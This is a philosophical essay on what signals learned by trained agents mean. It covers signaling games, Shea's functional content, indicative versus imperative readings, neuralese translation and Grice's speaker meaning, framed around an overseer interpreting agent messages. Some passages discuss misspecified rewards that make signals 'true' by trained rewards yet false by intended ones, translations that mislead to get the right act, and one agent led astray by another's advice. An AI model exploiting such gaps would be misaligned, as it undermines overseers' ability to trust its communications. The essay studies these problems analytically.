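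One objection is that such theories give signals contents that their senders cannot recognize. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, discusses a marmoset call that biologists interpret as announcing insects. Insects benefit marmosets because they contain protein, so a theory based only on benefit seems to imply that the call means "protein-rich objects". The theory would also seem to limit a vervet's leopard call to hunting leopards, since climbing a tree helps only if the leopard is hunting, yet vervets do not distinguish hungry leopards from full ones. Withrington proposes that a signal's content must also be among the things that normally cause the sender to produce it.

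The same difficulty could arise in training. Suppose a sender sees only the color of some boxes, the agents earn a reward when the receiver picks a heavy one, and all the heavy boxes in training are red. Benefit alone suggests that the signal means "heavy", while Withrington's condition favors "red". If the agents later meet a red box that isn't heavy, the signal is false if it means "heavy" but true if it means "red". An overseer who knew only the rewards could easily miss that the signal might mean "red".

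### Whether training counts as selection

Shea and colleagues require a selection process but do not specify its details. Shea later included learning from feedback among the processes that can determine what counts as success for a behavior, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts a network's weights, the strengths of its connections, in the direction that reduces its error. But functional content does not seem to depend on random variation. It requires that the payoffs in some states explain why the agents keep their rules, and they can do so whether an agent found a better rule by chance or a training algorithm calculated the direction of improvement. In any case, urn learners and networks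 trained with REINFORCE try signals at random.

The right kind of function is harder to find in a large language model, which first learns to predict the next word of a text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) asks whether such training gives a model any function that involves the world beyond the text. One possible source is further training on human judgments of the model's answers. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this training requires models to align their outputs with the state of the world. The connection to the world is more direct in a signaling game, because the reward depends on the state and the act.

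Many trained agents are frozen, meaning their weights no longer change. If functional content requires a process that maintains the signal now, a frozen pair's signals may have no functional content. In his version of teleosemantics, Godfrey-Smith looks for the reasons a signal stays in use, whereas Millikan looks for the reasons it evolved. Suppose A1 is no longer rewarded in S1 after training has ended. Agents that were still learning would eventually change their rules, but frozen agents would keep responding to M1 with A1. On Millikan's approach, M1 would still mean S1, and this would explain why the agents persist in a response that no longer works.

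In *Consequences of a Functional Account of Information*, Mann (2018) also holds that the information in a signal depends on the past, specifically on the occasions during the learning period that shaped the agent's present strategy. He does not say how to decide when that period begins and ends. His account suits frozen agents well because their training has a definite end. Developers may also select among agents more slowly, by keeping those that perform well and replacing the others.

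One drawback of defining functional content by history is that two identical systems can differ in whether their signals have it. Philosophers have long discussed Swampman, an imaginary being physically identical to an ordinary person but with no past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the case to machine learning and reports Shea's view that Swampman would not have settled representational content at first. By the same reasoning, if random initialization happened to give a network the weights of a trained sender, its signals would lack functional content, even though it behaved exactly like the trained one. The signals of a deliberate copy would have functional content, because the copy's weights come from the original's training.

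Functional content requires equilibrium, which agents that are still learning may not have reached. After two rounds, the urn learners of the first section had begun to favor one signaling system but were far from equilibrium, so their signals did not yet have functional content. Skyrms and Barrett nevertheless read the account as giving signals content far from equilibrium. The formula can be applied at any stage, since it requires only the payoffs, the frequencies and the agents' current rules. Before equilibrium, though, the result describes what currently earns a payoff, and further learning may change it.

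Functional content depends on the reward the agents received, even if their designers intended a different one. Suppose that the scoring program in the three-state game treats S2 as if it were S1, so that in S2 it gives a reward of 7 for A1, 0 for A2 and 2 for A3. The agents' rules are still an equilibrium, and M1 carries the same information as before. But the baseline rises to 4.67, and the gain from M1 is now 2.33 in both S1 and S2, so its functional content becomes "S1 or S2". An M1 sent in S2 is therefore true by the rewards that shaped the agents but false by the rewards their designers intended. Training on human judgments carries the same risk, because it rewards answers that people approve of, even by mistake. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a functionally true signal is harmless.

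### Signals that nobody heeds

Training can also produce informative signals that serve no function. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had pairs of neural networks play games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents could see the payoffs for every combination of acts. They exchanged messages, then acted at the same time. Each agent's message was correlated with the act it was about to perform.

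Changing an agent's message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89 percent of games with two acts each and in 99.9 percent of games with eight. The researchers also trained agents whose messages were replaced by random ones before delivery. The correlation between what an agent sent and what it did was about as strong as when messages arrived intact, although no message could have helped. In the two-act games, it was 0.198 with random messages and 0.202 with intact ones.

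The cause was the design of the networks, in which each agent used the same internal layers to choose its act and its message. Those layers had learned to separate situations by the act each one called for, so the messages reflected the act even when the part of the network that produced them received no training. With separate networks for acts and messages, the correlation fell to 0.028. The messages were also redundant, since an agent could predict the other's act about as well from the payoffs alone.

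These messages had informational content but no functional content, because the receiver had no distinctive response to them. The experiment also shows that, even if training is a selection process, it can produce features that were not selected for. Reward shaped the networks, but the correlation between messages and acts was a by-product that brought no reward. Lowe and colleagues called such a correlation positive signaling, and called an effect on the receiver positive listening. To measure listening, they proposed the causal influence of communication, which compares the receiver's choices when an experimenter changes only the message.

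Later researchers adopted the distinction and made the tests stricter. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) described positive listening as a fairly weak requirement and added a version that accounts for the receiver's sensitivity to different signals. Recent tests on language models go further and measure whether the content of a message helps. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied agents that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. They compared the receiver's performance when it was given the real message, no message, a message about a different problem, and a message it had generated itself.

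On a set of competition mathematics problems, messages raised the accuracy of the smaller of two models by 15 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the content of the right message accounted for the other 6.7. For the larger model, content accounted for only 1.9 points of a 10-point gain, too little to distinguish from zero with 40 problems. On easier arithmetic problems, receiving a message at all lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.2 points, while the message's content raised it by 5.2. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of 1 point. Zhang and Emu also found that a message could strongly affect the receiver's first word without improving its answers.

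Listening can do harm. In a case from *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent that was asked for the local temperature correctly chose a weather tool when it worked alone. When another agent advised it to look for the result among its stored messages, it followed the advice and made the wrong choice. This would count as successful listening if measured by causal influence, but not by functional content, which also requires a gain.

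Whether a message produces a gain depends on what the receiver can do without it. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) tested delivering messages to agents about to use software tools, and found that the effects differed sharply depending on what information the agent needed. Some agents lacked a means of lookup that only another agent could supply. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) likewise keeps the receiver's instructions and the agents' initial work the same while varying the message. Such comparisons come close to measuring the gain in Shea and colleagues' formula, although they do not identify which states of the world produced it.

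### Objections to the account

Because of the baseline, a signal's functional content can depend on payoffs that the signal plays no part in producing. In the three-state game, M1 earns exactly the baseline in S2. If A3 earned 9.4 in S3 instead of 10, the baseline would fall to 3.8, and the functional content of M1 would change from "S1" to "S1 or S2", even though the sender never uses M1 in S3 and the receiver never answers it with A3. One can reply that only the verbal summary changes so abruptly. The small change in payoff moves the vector only slightly, from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.94, 0.06, 0).

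A deeper worry is that this baseline may not correspond to anything in the training. If urn learners added as many balls as they earned in each round, a round in S2 would add four balls in favor of M1 and A1, even though its gain over the baseline is zero. Shea and colleagues can answer that they want to identify successful coordination, which requires a standard of comparison. But one could instead compare each payoff with what A3, the best act without signals, would earn in the same state. M1 would then gain 5 in S1 and 4 in S2, so it would mean "S1 or S2", as in the original decoding table. M2 would gain nothing, because the receiver would have performed A3 in S3 anyway, so it would lose its functional content. That is at least as hard to accept as the original result for M1. Zhang and Emu face a similar choice of baseline, since on the arithmetic problems the smaller model's messages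 beat messages about other problems but not the ones the receiver generated for itself.

Costly signals create a different difficulty. In some versions of the Philip Sidney game, the sender and receiver coordinate perfectly, but signaling lowers their payoffs so much that both would do better without it. There is then no state in which both agents do better than their baselines, so the signals have no functional content. Shea and colleagues offer two replies and leave the choice open. The first accepts the result, since functional content was not meant to be present in every case of coordination. The second uses a more local baseline, comparing the equilibrium with nearby situations in which both agents do worse. The second reply seems more useful to an overseer, because costly signals may still guide everything the receiver does.

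The account also has trouble when a signal benefits the sender and the receiver on different occasions. Shea and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states in which both agents can earn 2 every time by ignoring the signals. At one equilibrium, the sender uses M1 in both S1 and S2. The receiver's response earns the sender 5 and the receiver 0 in S1, and the reverse in S2. Each agent averages 2.5 after M1, which is more than 2, so signaling benefits them both. But they don't both benefit in either state, so M1 has no shared functional content.

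One solution is to give the signal two contents, S1 for the sender and S2 for the receiver, which makes the conflict between them visible. Another is to treat S1 and S2 as one state, in which both agents gain on average. Shea and colleagues have no rule for when to merge states, and they worry that merging too freely would make every case of partial pooling count as perfect signaling about broader states.

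## Whether a signal reports a state or directs an action

The decoding table for the three-state game lists states, but it could just as well list the receiver's acts, with "perform A1" beside M1. In English, grammar usually shows whether a sentence is indicative, like "the door is closed", or imperative, like "close the door". M1 has no grammar, so an overseer translating it into English has to choose between the two.

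Lewis saw that the signals in his games can be read either as reporting a state or as directing an action. Two lanterns in the church tower could mean that the British were coming by sea, or that Revere should warn people of an attack by sea. In *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, Franke defines a signal's indicative meaning as the set of states in which the sender uses it, and its imperative meaning as the set of acts it triggers.

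In the two-state game, it makes little difference whether a signal is read as a report or an instruction. Each state has one right act, so anyone who knows the payoffs can work out the act from the state or the state from the act. This is no longer possible in the three-state game. Someone who hears "perform A1" and assumes that this is the best act will conclude that the state is S1, the only state where A1 is best, but half the time the state will be S2. An M1 sent in S2 is true if it is read as the report "the state is S1 or S2", but it is second-best advice if it is read as the instruction "perform A1", because A2 would have earned more.

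The gap between a signal's indicative and imperative meanings can be wider. Franke describes a game with six ordered states, which we can think of as heights, and only two signals. The receiver guesses the height, and both agents earn more the closer the guess is. The sender uses one signal for the three lowest heights, and the receiver responds by guessing the middle one. The signal's indicative meaning is "height 1, 2 or 3", but its imperative meaning is "guess 2". Anyone who took that instruction as a report that the height is 2 would be wrong two times out of three.

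### Who has to deliberate

*Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) summarizes Lewis's proposal that the difference between reporting a state and directing an action lies in which agent has to deliberate. A signal is indicative if the receiver must deliberate and the sender need not, and imperative if the sender must deliberate and the receiver must simply act. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. For example, a doctor usually tells patients what to do because patients cannot work out the treatment from the diagnosis. But someone about to make a decision often wants information, not orders.

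Huttegger finds the same contrast among animals. When vervet monkeys hear the snake call, they stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so one might read the call as indicative. They usually respond to the leopard call by running straight up a tree, which suggests that call is imperative. California ground squirrels usually give one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the ground call for a distant bird and the air call for a ground predator that is already close. The calls make more sense if the ground call reports a slow danger, which the other squirrels can watch, and the air call directs them to run.

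Huttegger models this by having each agent in the two-state game also choose whether to deliberate. Only the sender should deliberate in S1, and only the receiver in S2. The agents earn 1 if the receiver performs the right act and the right agent has deliberated, and nothing otherwise. This game has 54 equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, but only two are strict. In both, the signal for S1 is imperative and the signal for S2 is indicative. Simulated populations always evolved to one of these two, reaching each about half the time.

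In another version, the agents could earn something even if the wrong agent deliberated. About 80 percent of the simulations still ended with one signal of each kind. In the rest, one agent always deliberated and the other never did, so both signals were of the same kind. Huttegger points out that the distinction loses its meaning if the payoffs do not depend on who deliberates. The model therefore shows that agents can learn to divide the deliberation between them when the division affects their payoffs.

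In the three-state game, the distinction between reporting a state and directing an action does not matter. Each agent follows a fixed rule and the payoffs depend only on the state and the act, so M1 is neutral on Lewis's test. For neural networks, the test also requires a definition of deliberation. Huttegger counts as deliberation any process that takes in information and produces an output such as a decision, and admits that directness is a matter of degree. If the test depended on the amount of computation, a developer could turn M1 from an instruction into a report by adding layers to the receiver, even if both agents' rules stayed the same.

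Another objection is that linguists do not decide whether a sentence is imperative by checking whether anyone deliberated before saying it. Franke raises this in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012), and argues that models should use the criteria linguists use to distinguish clause types across languages.

### Information about the state or about the act

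Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that Huttegger's model leaves out an important asymmetry. A report should settle what the state is without settling what to do, and an instruction should do the reverse. At Huttegger's two strict equilibria, each signal settles both. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes the model Zollman proposed instead.

Zollman's game has one sender and two receivers. In state S1 the first receiver should perform A1 and the second A2, and in S2 they should swap. The sender can send each receiver a different signal. At one kind of equilibrium, both receivers get M1 in S1 and M2 in S2, and they respond to the same signal with different acts. Someone who overheard M1 would know the state but, without knowing which receiver the signal was for, could not tell whether A1 or A2 would follow. M1 therefore carries one bit of information about the state and none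 about the act, and Zollman counts it as indicative.

At the other kind of equilibrium, the sender sends M1 to whichever receiver should perform A1 and M2 to the other. Both receivers respond to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A2. Someone who overheard M1 would know the act but not the state, so M1 is imperative. The agents earn the same at both kinds of equilibrium.

By this test, M1 in the three-state game is imperative, because it makes A1 certain but leaves two states possible. M2 makes both the state and the act certain, so it is neither indicative nor imperative. But the sender groups S1 with S2 only because it has no third signal, and a sender reporting the state as precisely as it could would do the same. With only one receiver, then, the agents' behavior doesn't show whether M1 is a report or an instruction. Adding a second receiver that needed to perform different acts would be a better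 test. M1 would look like a report if the sender learned to send it to both receivers in S1 and S2, and like an instruction if the sender learned to send each receiver the signal for that receiver's act.

Chen adds that many languages mark the distinction with a separate part of the sentence, so "the door is closed" and "close the door" can share some content. In Chen's game, each message has two parts. One tracks a feature of the state that bears on the right act, and the other tracks whether the receiver must also use an observation that only it can make. Chen interprets the message as indicative when the receiver has to combine it with this observation, and as imperative when the message alone determines the act.

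Agents that learned from urns could arrive at this arrangement. The two parts had these separate jobs in about a third of the runs that ended in one of the game's perfect signaling systems. Chen accepts that one could also read both parts as reports. The criterion gives an odd result for Capone's grid puzzles, where the executor must apply the speaker's message to a new grid. The message alone doesn't determine what the executor should produce, so it would count as indicative, although its natural translation would be an instruction such as "rotate the grid".

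### Matching beliefs or matching behavior

Anyone building a translator for learned signals has to choose between the two readings. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes an early attempt to build one. The agents were neural networks that exchanged lists of 64 numbers, called neuralese. Nobody spoke both neuralese and English, so there were no translated texts to learn from. But people could play the same games as the agents, so the researchers could compare the situations in which each side sent its messages.

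"Translating Neuralese" distinguishes two standards for a good translation. By the semantic standard, a message and its translation should lead a listener to assign the same probability to each state the speaker might be in, given what the listener can already see. By the pragmatic standard, they should lead the listener to act in the same way.

An example with three shapes shows how the standards can conflict. One shape is large and has few sides. The other two, a large hexagon and a small shape, have many sides. One language has a name for every shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many". A speaker knows which shape is the target, and a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size.

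Suppose the target is the hexagon and a translator must put the word "hexagon" into the poorer language. To a listener who hears "many", the target is equally likely to be the hexagon or the small shape, so the listener has only an even chance of pulling the right lever. A listener who hears "few" will be wrongly certain that the target is the few-sided shape, but will pull the right lever because that shape is also large. "Many" is therefore the better translation by the semantic standard, and "few" is better by the pragmatic standard. A translator that aims at the right act may have to "lie", as Andreas and colleagues put it.

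The researchers chose the semantic standard and turned it into a measurement. They calculate what an ideal listener would believe after each message, using Bayes' rule and the probability that the speaker sends the message in each state. They then measure how far the belief after the translation diverges from the belief after the original:

divergence = sum over states of P(state given message) × log [ P(state given message) / P(state given translation) ]

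This is the formula for Skyrms's quantity of information, with the probabilities after the translation in place of those before the signal. The divergence is zero if the two beliefs are identical. With natural logarithms, the divergence from "hexagon" to "many" is log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence from "hexagon" to "few" is infinite, because "few" rules out the true state.

Two messages can also lead to the same belief in one context and to different beliefs in another. If a listener must choose between a small red bird and a large brown one, "red" and "small" are equally good clues, but "small" doesn't help if both birds are small. Andreas and colleagues therefore average the divergence over contexts, giving most weight to those in which both the message and the proposed translation are likely. From the phrases that people used in the game, the translator picks the one with the lowest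 average divergence.

Applying this method to M1 gives the original decoding table. "The state is S1 or S2" leads to the same belief as M1, so the divergence is zero. But if the available phrases name only single states, the semantic standard favors neither "the state is S1" nor "the state is S2", because each rules out a state that is just as likely after M1 as the one it names. The pragmatic standard favors "the state is S1", because a listener who believed it would perform A1.

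### The cost of matching beliefs

Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward is lost when a translator ignores the listener's acts, even in a game that rewards acts. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that the average divergence between a message and its translation is at most D. Hearing the translation instead of understanding the original then lowers a listener's average reward by at most the square root of 2D. If D is 0.02, for example, the loss is at most 0.2.

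The proof uses a simpler measure of how much two beliefs differ, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. By a standard inequality, the average gap is at most the square root of D/2. An act's expected reward under one belief differs from its expected reward under the other by at most the gap. The listener who hears the translation chooses the best act according to the translated belief. Relative to the original belief, the translation can understate the expected reward of a better act by up to the gap and overstate that of the chosen act by the same amount. The listener therefore loses at most twice the gap, which on average is no more than the square root of 2D.

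The guarantee is useful only when D is small. Once D reaches 0.5, the possible loss is 1, which is the whole range of rewards. The divergence from "hexagon" to "many" is above 0.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the researchers' own example.

The proof also assumes a rational listener, one who chooses the act with the highest expected reward given the probabilities of the states. Andreas and colleagues think that most flexible networks trained by gradient descent will come close to this. That may hold under training conditions, but a receiver whose weights are frozen can stop being rational when the frequencies of the states change. A human listener also needs to know the payoffs. In Lewis's terms, the theorem concerns a receiver who can deliberate well and so has little need of instructions. By contrast, a patient who cannot choose a treatment would gain little from an accurate translation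 of the diagnosis.

### Tests on colors, birds and driving

The researchers tested their translator on three games. In two, a speaker had to tell a listener which of two colors, or which of two photographs of birds, was the target. In the third, two players had to drive their cars to their destinations without colliding, although neither could see the other's car. To learn how people communicate in the driving game, they recorded close to 400 games between pairs of people, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages.

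Two simpler methods served as baselines for belief matching. One picked a translation at random. The other, direct translation, picked the phrase people were most likely to use in the situations where the agents sent the message. Direct translation can favor a phrase just because it is common. In the driving game, if some people give their absolute position and others a relative one, belief matching can find the system that corresponds to the agents' messages even if few people use it.

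To test belief, the researchers gave a listener a translated message and two possible situations and asked it to guess which one the speaker had been in. For translations into English, the listener was a simple statistical model of a person. The model's judgments matched those of real people 83 percent of the time for colors and 77 percent for both birds and driving. Random guessing would match about half the time.

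Belief matching did best in both directions for colors and birds. With translated color messages, the simulated person even did slightly better than with messages from people, which suggests that the agents had found a better way to describe colors. Driving was much harder:

| Method | Simulated person understands agent | Agent understands person | Reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
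| Random | 50% | 50% | 1.35 | 64% |
| Direct | 45% | 45% | 1.49 | 67% |
| Belief matching | 57% | 61% | 1.54 | 67% |

The columns on understanding give the share of correct guesses. Without translation, the simulated person guessed correctly from human messages 77 percent of the time, and the agents did so from each other's messages 85 percent of the time. Belief matching therefore recovered only a small part of what the agents' driving messages conveyed. The simulated person also disagrees with real people nearly a quarter of the time, so its results are weak evidence that a person would do better than chance with these translations.

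The last two columns come from a test of behavior in which a trained agent drove with a simulated partner. The partner replayed a real person's moves and messages from an earlier game and ignored everything the agent sent. The test measured how well the agent could use translated human messages, but not whether a person could act on translations of the agent's messages. Two agents that shared a language earned 1.93 and completed 71 percent of their games.

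### Whether understanding favors belief

None of these experiments compared belief matching with a translator designed to produce the right acts. Andreas and colleagues argued for the semantic standard because they wanted people to form true beliefs about how the agents work, and the hexagon example shows that a translation can produce the right act by creating a false belief.

True beliefs also remain useful when the task changes. If the levers were relabeled so that the listener had to sort the shapes by number of sides, "many" would lead to the right lever and "few" to the wrong one. An overseer often wants to use what the agents know for a purpose the agents don't share, so this is a good reason not to accept "few".

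But the example depends on a language that can only describe shapes. If the translator could say "pull the lever marked large", the listener would do the right thing without believing anything false. Translating the signal as "few" misleads the listener because it presents an instruction as a report. This is a reason to distinguish instructions from reports, but it doesn't show that every signal should be translated as a report.

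A true belief about the state can also leave an overseer with a false belief about the agents. If S2 becomes so common that A2 is the better response to M1, an overseer who reads M1 as "the state is S1 or S2" and assumes that the receiver is rational will expect A2. But a frozen receiver will still perform A1. The overseer could avoid the mistake by also knowing that M1 leads the receiver to perform A1, which is equally a true belief about the system.

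Matching beliefs does not capture this, because the calculation uses only the sender's side of the protocol. It compares the states in which agents and people send their messages, and assumes an ideal listener for both. Two senders that work quite differently internally would get the same translations if they sent the same messages in the same states. The method would also translate the messages that receivers mostly ignored in Lowe and colleagues' experiment, and the translations would look like a conversation to an overseer.

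## What a sender means by a signal: Grice's account

A translation that reads like a conversation suggests that the sender is trying to tell the receiver something. The informational and functional accounts do not require the sender to have this aim. Paul Grice held that the kind of meaning that words have depends on what a speaker intends, so a signal sent without this aim would lack that kind of meaning.

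### Natural and non-natural meaning

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins with two uses of the verb "mean". Someone who says that a patient's spots mean measles cannot go on to say that the patient doesn't have measles. But someone who says that three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full can add that the conductor is mistaken and the bus isn't full. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice calls the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings non-natural.

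Grice argues that habit is not enough to explain non-natural meaning. A sign does not have this kind of meaning just because people tend to produce it when they have a certain belief and their audience has learned to form that belief on perceiving it. For example, people tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and anyone who sees them do it will conclude that they are going to one. Yet putting on a tail coat does not mean "I am going to a dance" in the way that the rings of the bus bell mean "the bus is full".

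The objection applies to trained agents because their rules for M1 are learned habits of this kind. Informational content measures the effects of those habits. If Grice is right, no such measurement can show that an agent means anything by M1.

Grice also objects that habits explain at most what a sign usually means, since a speaker may mean something else by it on a particular occasion. He is inclined to treat what speakers mean on particular occasions as more basic, and to explain a sign's usual meaning by what people generally intend when they use it.

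### The three intentions

According to Grice, a speaker who means something must want the audience to believe it and also to recognize what the speaker is trying to do. The second condition corrects one of the simpler definitions he considers before reaching his own, that speakers mean whatever they try to make an audience believe. Under that definition, a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene, hoping that a detective will suspect its owner, would mean that the owner is the murderer. Grice thinks that the man means nothing by it.

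Grice argues that a sender can intend the receiver to believe something, and intend her to recognize that intention, without meaning anything by the signal. In his example, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But the head would convince her whatever she thought of Herod's purpose, so Grice denies that Herod means anything by it.

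Grice makes the same point with the example of a man who shows Mr. X a photograph of Mrs. X being too familiar with someone else. The photograph would arouse Mr. X's suspicions even if the man had left it in the room by accident. If the man drew the scene instead, Mr. X would become suspicious only if he thought the man was trying to inform him of something and wasn't just doodling. Grice concludes that the man means something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

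A sender who means something by a signal therefore has three intentions:

1. The receiver should respond in a certain way, by forming a belief or performing an act.
2. The receiver should recognize that the sender intends this response.
3. The receiver should respond at least partly because of this recognition.

We say what the sender meant by identifying the response the sender intended. The response must also be within the receiver's control, so that recognizing the intention gives the receiver a reason to respond. Grice imagines someone who automatically blushes when they recognize a special grunt as a request to blush. He doubts that the grunt means anything, because recognizing the request causes the blush without giving the person a reason to blush.

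When a speaker gives someone information to make them act, Grice counts only the information as what the speaker meant. This gives another way to decide whether M1 is a report or an instruction. M1 is a report if the sender intends the receiver to believe that the state is S1 or S2 and to work out the act from that belief, and an instruction if the sender intends only that the receiver do A1. Two senders could therefore follow the same rule and mean different things by M1.

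Grice thinks that we judge what speakers intend much as we judge what people intend by other acts, from what is usual and from their evident purposes. If a man calls for a pump at a fire, for example, we assume he wants a fire pump, not a bicycle pump. Grice does not suppose that speakers rehearse their intentions before they speak, so the absence of a conscious plan would not be enough to show that a trained agent means nothing.

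### Lewis's derivation

Lewis argued that agents who signal by convention normally satisfy Grice's definition. His argument follows the reasoning that could justify the sender's choice, and Staudacher reconstructs it in detail. In the lantern case, the argument would go as follows.

The sexton sees the British coming by sea and hangs two lanterns. Because both men know the code, the sexton expects Revere to infer that the attack is by sea. Revere knows the sexton wants Revere's warning to fit the attack, so the sexton expects Revere to recognize this wish. The sexton also expects Revere to recognize that he expects the lanterns to produce the warning. For Lewis, to intend a result is to expect and want it, so the sexton expects Revere to recognize his intention. In Lewis's version of Grice's last condition, the sexton also expects this recognition to help bring about the warning, and does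 not assume Revere would give it anyway.

Staudacher could not see how the conclusion about recognition followed from the steps Lewis gave, and supplied further premises. The completed argument makes these demands on the agents' minds:

- The agents have common knowledge of the game and the convention.
- The sender has seen the state and wants the receiver to perform the act that suits it.
- The sender is rational enough to believe what it has reason to believe.
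- The sender expects the receiver to be rational.
- The sender expects the receiver to expect the sender to be rational.

Lewis's definition of a convention does not include rationality, so the last three premises are additions. Staudacher concludes that Lewis was too quick to call the argument a proof. He also objects to the definition of intending, because it seems possible to expect and want something without intending it, as when a farmer expects and wants rain but cannot intend it.

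On Franke's reading, the agents need not go through this reasoning, as long as it could justify what they do. This makes the argument's requirements easier to meet, but reasoning that could justify an agent's behavior doesn't show that the agent intends anything. The same reasoning could justify the rules that two urn learners arrive at, even though urns have no expectations. Franke therefore limits the argument to agents to whom it makes sense to ascribe such reasoning, which he thinks rules out flowers and neurons, and presumably animals.

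The argument also has to be modified before it applies to M1, even if the agents are perfectly rational people. A receiver who gets M1 can infer only that the state is S1 or S2. In S2, the sender would most like the receiver to perform A2, but no signal can bring that about. The sender can only choose between getting A1 and getting A3, and it prefers A1 in both states. The receiver can work this out and so recognize that the sender is trying to get A1.

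If the sender instead intends to produce a belief, that belief can only be that the state is S1 or S2. A sender who sees S1 might want the receiver to believe that the state is S1, but cannot expect M1 to produce that belief in a receiver who knows the rules. For rational agents, then, speaker meaning agrees with the original decoding table, not with the functional content "S1".

### Three senders

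The simplest trained sender is a lookup policy, a fixed table that gives a signal for each state. In the three-state game, the table needs only three lines. The sender sends M1 in S1 because the table pairs them, and would keep doing so if the receiver swapped its responses. Lewis would not count this sender as a party to a convention. His first definition requires everyone to expect everyone else to conform, and he adds that a child who conforms without a reason is not a party to the convention. A sender still learning from urns would eventually change its signals if the receiver changed, but only because its own rewards had fallen.

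Suppose instead that a sender network contains a model of its partner. For each signal, the model predicts the receiver's act, and the sender picks the signal whose predicted act yields the highest reward in the current state. If the receiver swapped its responses, this sender would swap its signals as soon as its model predicted the new responses. It seems reasonable to say that the sender sends M1 in order to get the receiver to do A1, and so has the first of Grice's intentions.

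But the model maps signals directly to acts and doesn't represent what the receiver thinks the sender wants. Grice contrasts a policeman who stops a car by waving with one who stops it by standing in its way. The policeman standing in the road doesn't need the driver to recognize any intention, and this sender doesn't need the receiver to recognize one either. To have all three intentions, the sender would need to model a receiver that considers what the sender is trying to do, and that might not perform A1 if it thought M1 had been sent by accident.

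If the receiver is itself a lookup policy, it answers M1 with A1 no matter where the signal came from. A sender that modeled this receiver accurately could not expect recognition of its intention to play any part, so, oddly, it could not mean anything by M1 on Grice's account. The same is true of an engineer who typed M1 into the system to make the receiver perform A1. Whether a sender means something therefore depends on its beliefs about the receiver as well as on its own sophistication.

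A language-model agent comes closer, because it can meet every premise on Staudacher's list, at least in words. Its developers can describe the game and both rules to it, and before it sends M1, it can write that the receiver will see that it wants A1. Grice says that an explicit plan is strong but not conclusive evidence of what a speaker intends, because a speaker can announce a plan and then slip back into an old habit. An overseer could test whether the written plan guides the signal by altering the plan and seeing whether the signal changes.

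Asking the agent afterward what it meant is less reliable. Grice notes that even a person's answer, in very difficult cases, is more like a decision than a memory, as when a philosopher has to explain an obscure passage in his own work. An overseer would have to rule out that a language model's explanation was also a new interpretation.

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 standards for exchanging messages between such agents. Most ensure that a message arrives and has the right format, but offer limited means of checking that the receiver recognizes what the sender intended by a request. A human travel agent told to "book a flight to Springfield" would ask which Springfield, but the standards have no built-in way to prompt that question. Older standards such as KQML and FIPA-ACL let agents exchange explicit statements of belief and intention, but they depended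 on hand-built vocabularies and were often too rigid for open-ended use.

### How much intention a machine needs

Skyrms would see no need to look for these intentions, because he holds that all meaning is natural. Franke sees the appeal of this view but also wants a notion of meaning that can separate proper from improper uses, and he looks for it in the history of the rules. On his proposal, a signal means a state if the sender came to use it in that state because of how the receiver responds, and the receiver came to respond that way because the sender uses it in that state. As in Grice's definition, what each agent does depends on the other, but Franke explains this dependence by evolution rather than by the receiver recognizing the sender's intentions.

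Amadae (2018) argues in *Game Theory, Cheap Talk and Post-Truth Politics* that replacing intention with signaling loses an important part of communication, the commitment to truthfulness. In Lewis's games, agents send true signals because their interests coincide. Once their interests diverge, they will send false ones whenever that benefits them. Grice and the philosopher John Searle, as Amadae reads them, hold that communication presupposes a commitment to truthfulness, which even a liar exploits. The sender in the three-state game has made no such commitment, so an overseer can rely on M1 only as long as the payoffs and the training keep it reliable.

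Other philosophers still tie meaning to the speaker's mind but require less of the speaker. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, follow an earlier proposal to replace intentions with objectives. An agent can have an objective even if it has little confidence of achieving it. Objectives also don't seem to require consciousness, which some kinds of intention may require.

Green and Michel distinguish objectives from goals. A robot vacuum cleaner has goals because it adjusts its behavior until it reaches a certain result, but we can explain what it does without supposing that it represents anything. To have beliefs, a machine needs representations in the form of propositions, such as "the marble is in the bowl", and must treat them as describing how the world is. To believe this particular proposition, it must also be able to tell marbles from dice and infer that a marble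 in the bowl is not in the cup. Objectives must meet similar conditions, but the machine treats them as describing how the world should become.

By these standards, a lookup policy has no objectives, and a sender that predicts its partner's acts might have only goals. A language-model agent that can draw inferences from "the state is S1 or S2" and from "the receiver should perform A1" is a much better candidate for having objectives.

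Green and Michel then argue that some machines could assert or warn by acting as proxies, without the intentions about recognition that Grice requires. A tax official who writes that someone owes money speaks for the state, and needs no further intentions about what the reader will recognize. Green and Michel imagine two machines that similarly speak for a town. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and mails fines. RobotCop patrols the road, questions drivers and uses discretion in deciding whether to fine them. Green and Michel credit RobotCop, but not Traffic I, with objectives.

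One premise in the formal version of Green and Michel's argument is that any machine that signals as a proxy, within the limits of what its principal is committed to, performs a speech act with communicative objectives. Traffic I fits this description, so the premise implies that it has the communicative objectives Green and Michel say it lacks. The argument works better if it covers only machines like RobotCop, but Green and Michel claim only that such machines are technologically possible.

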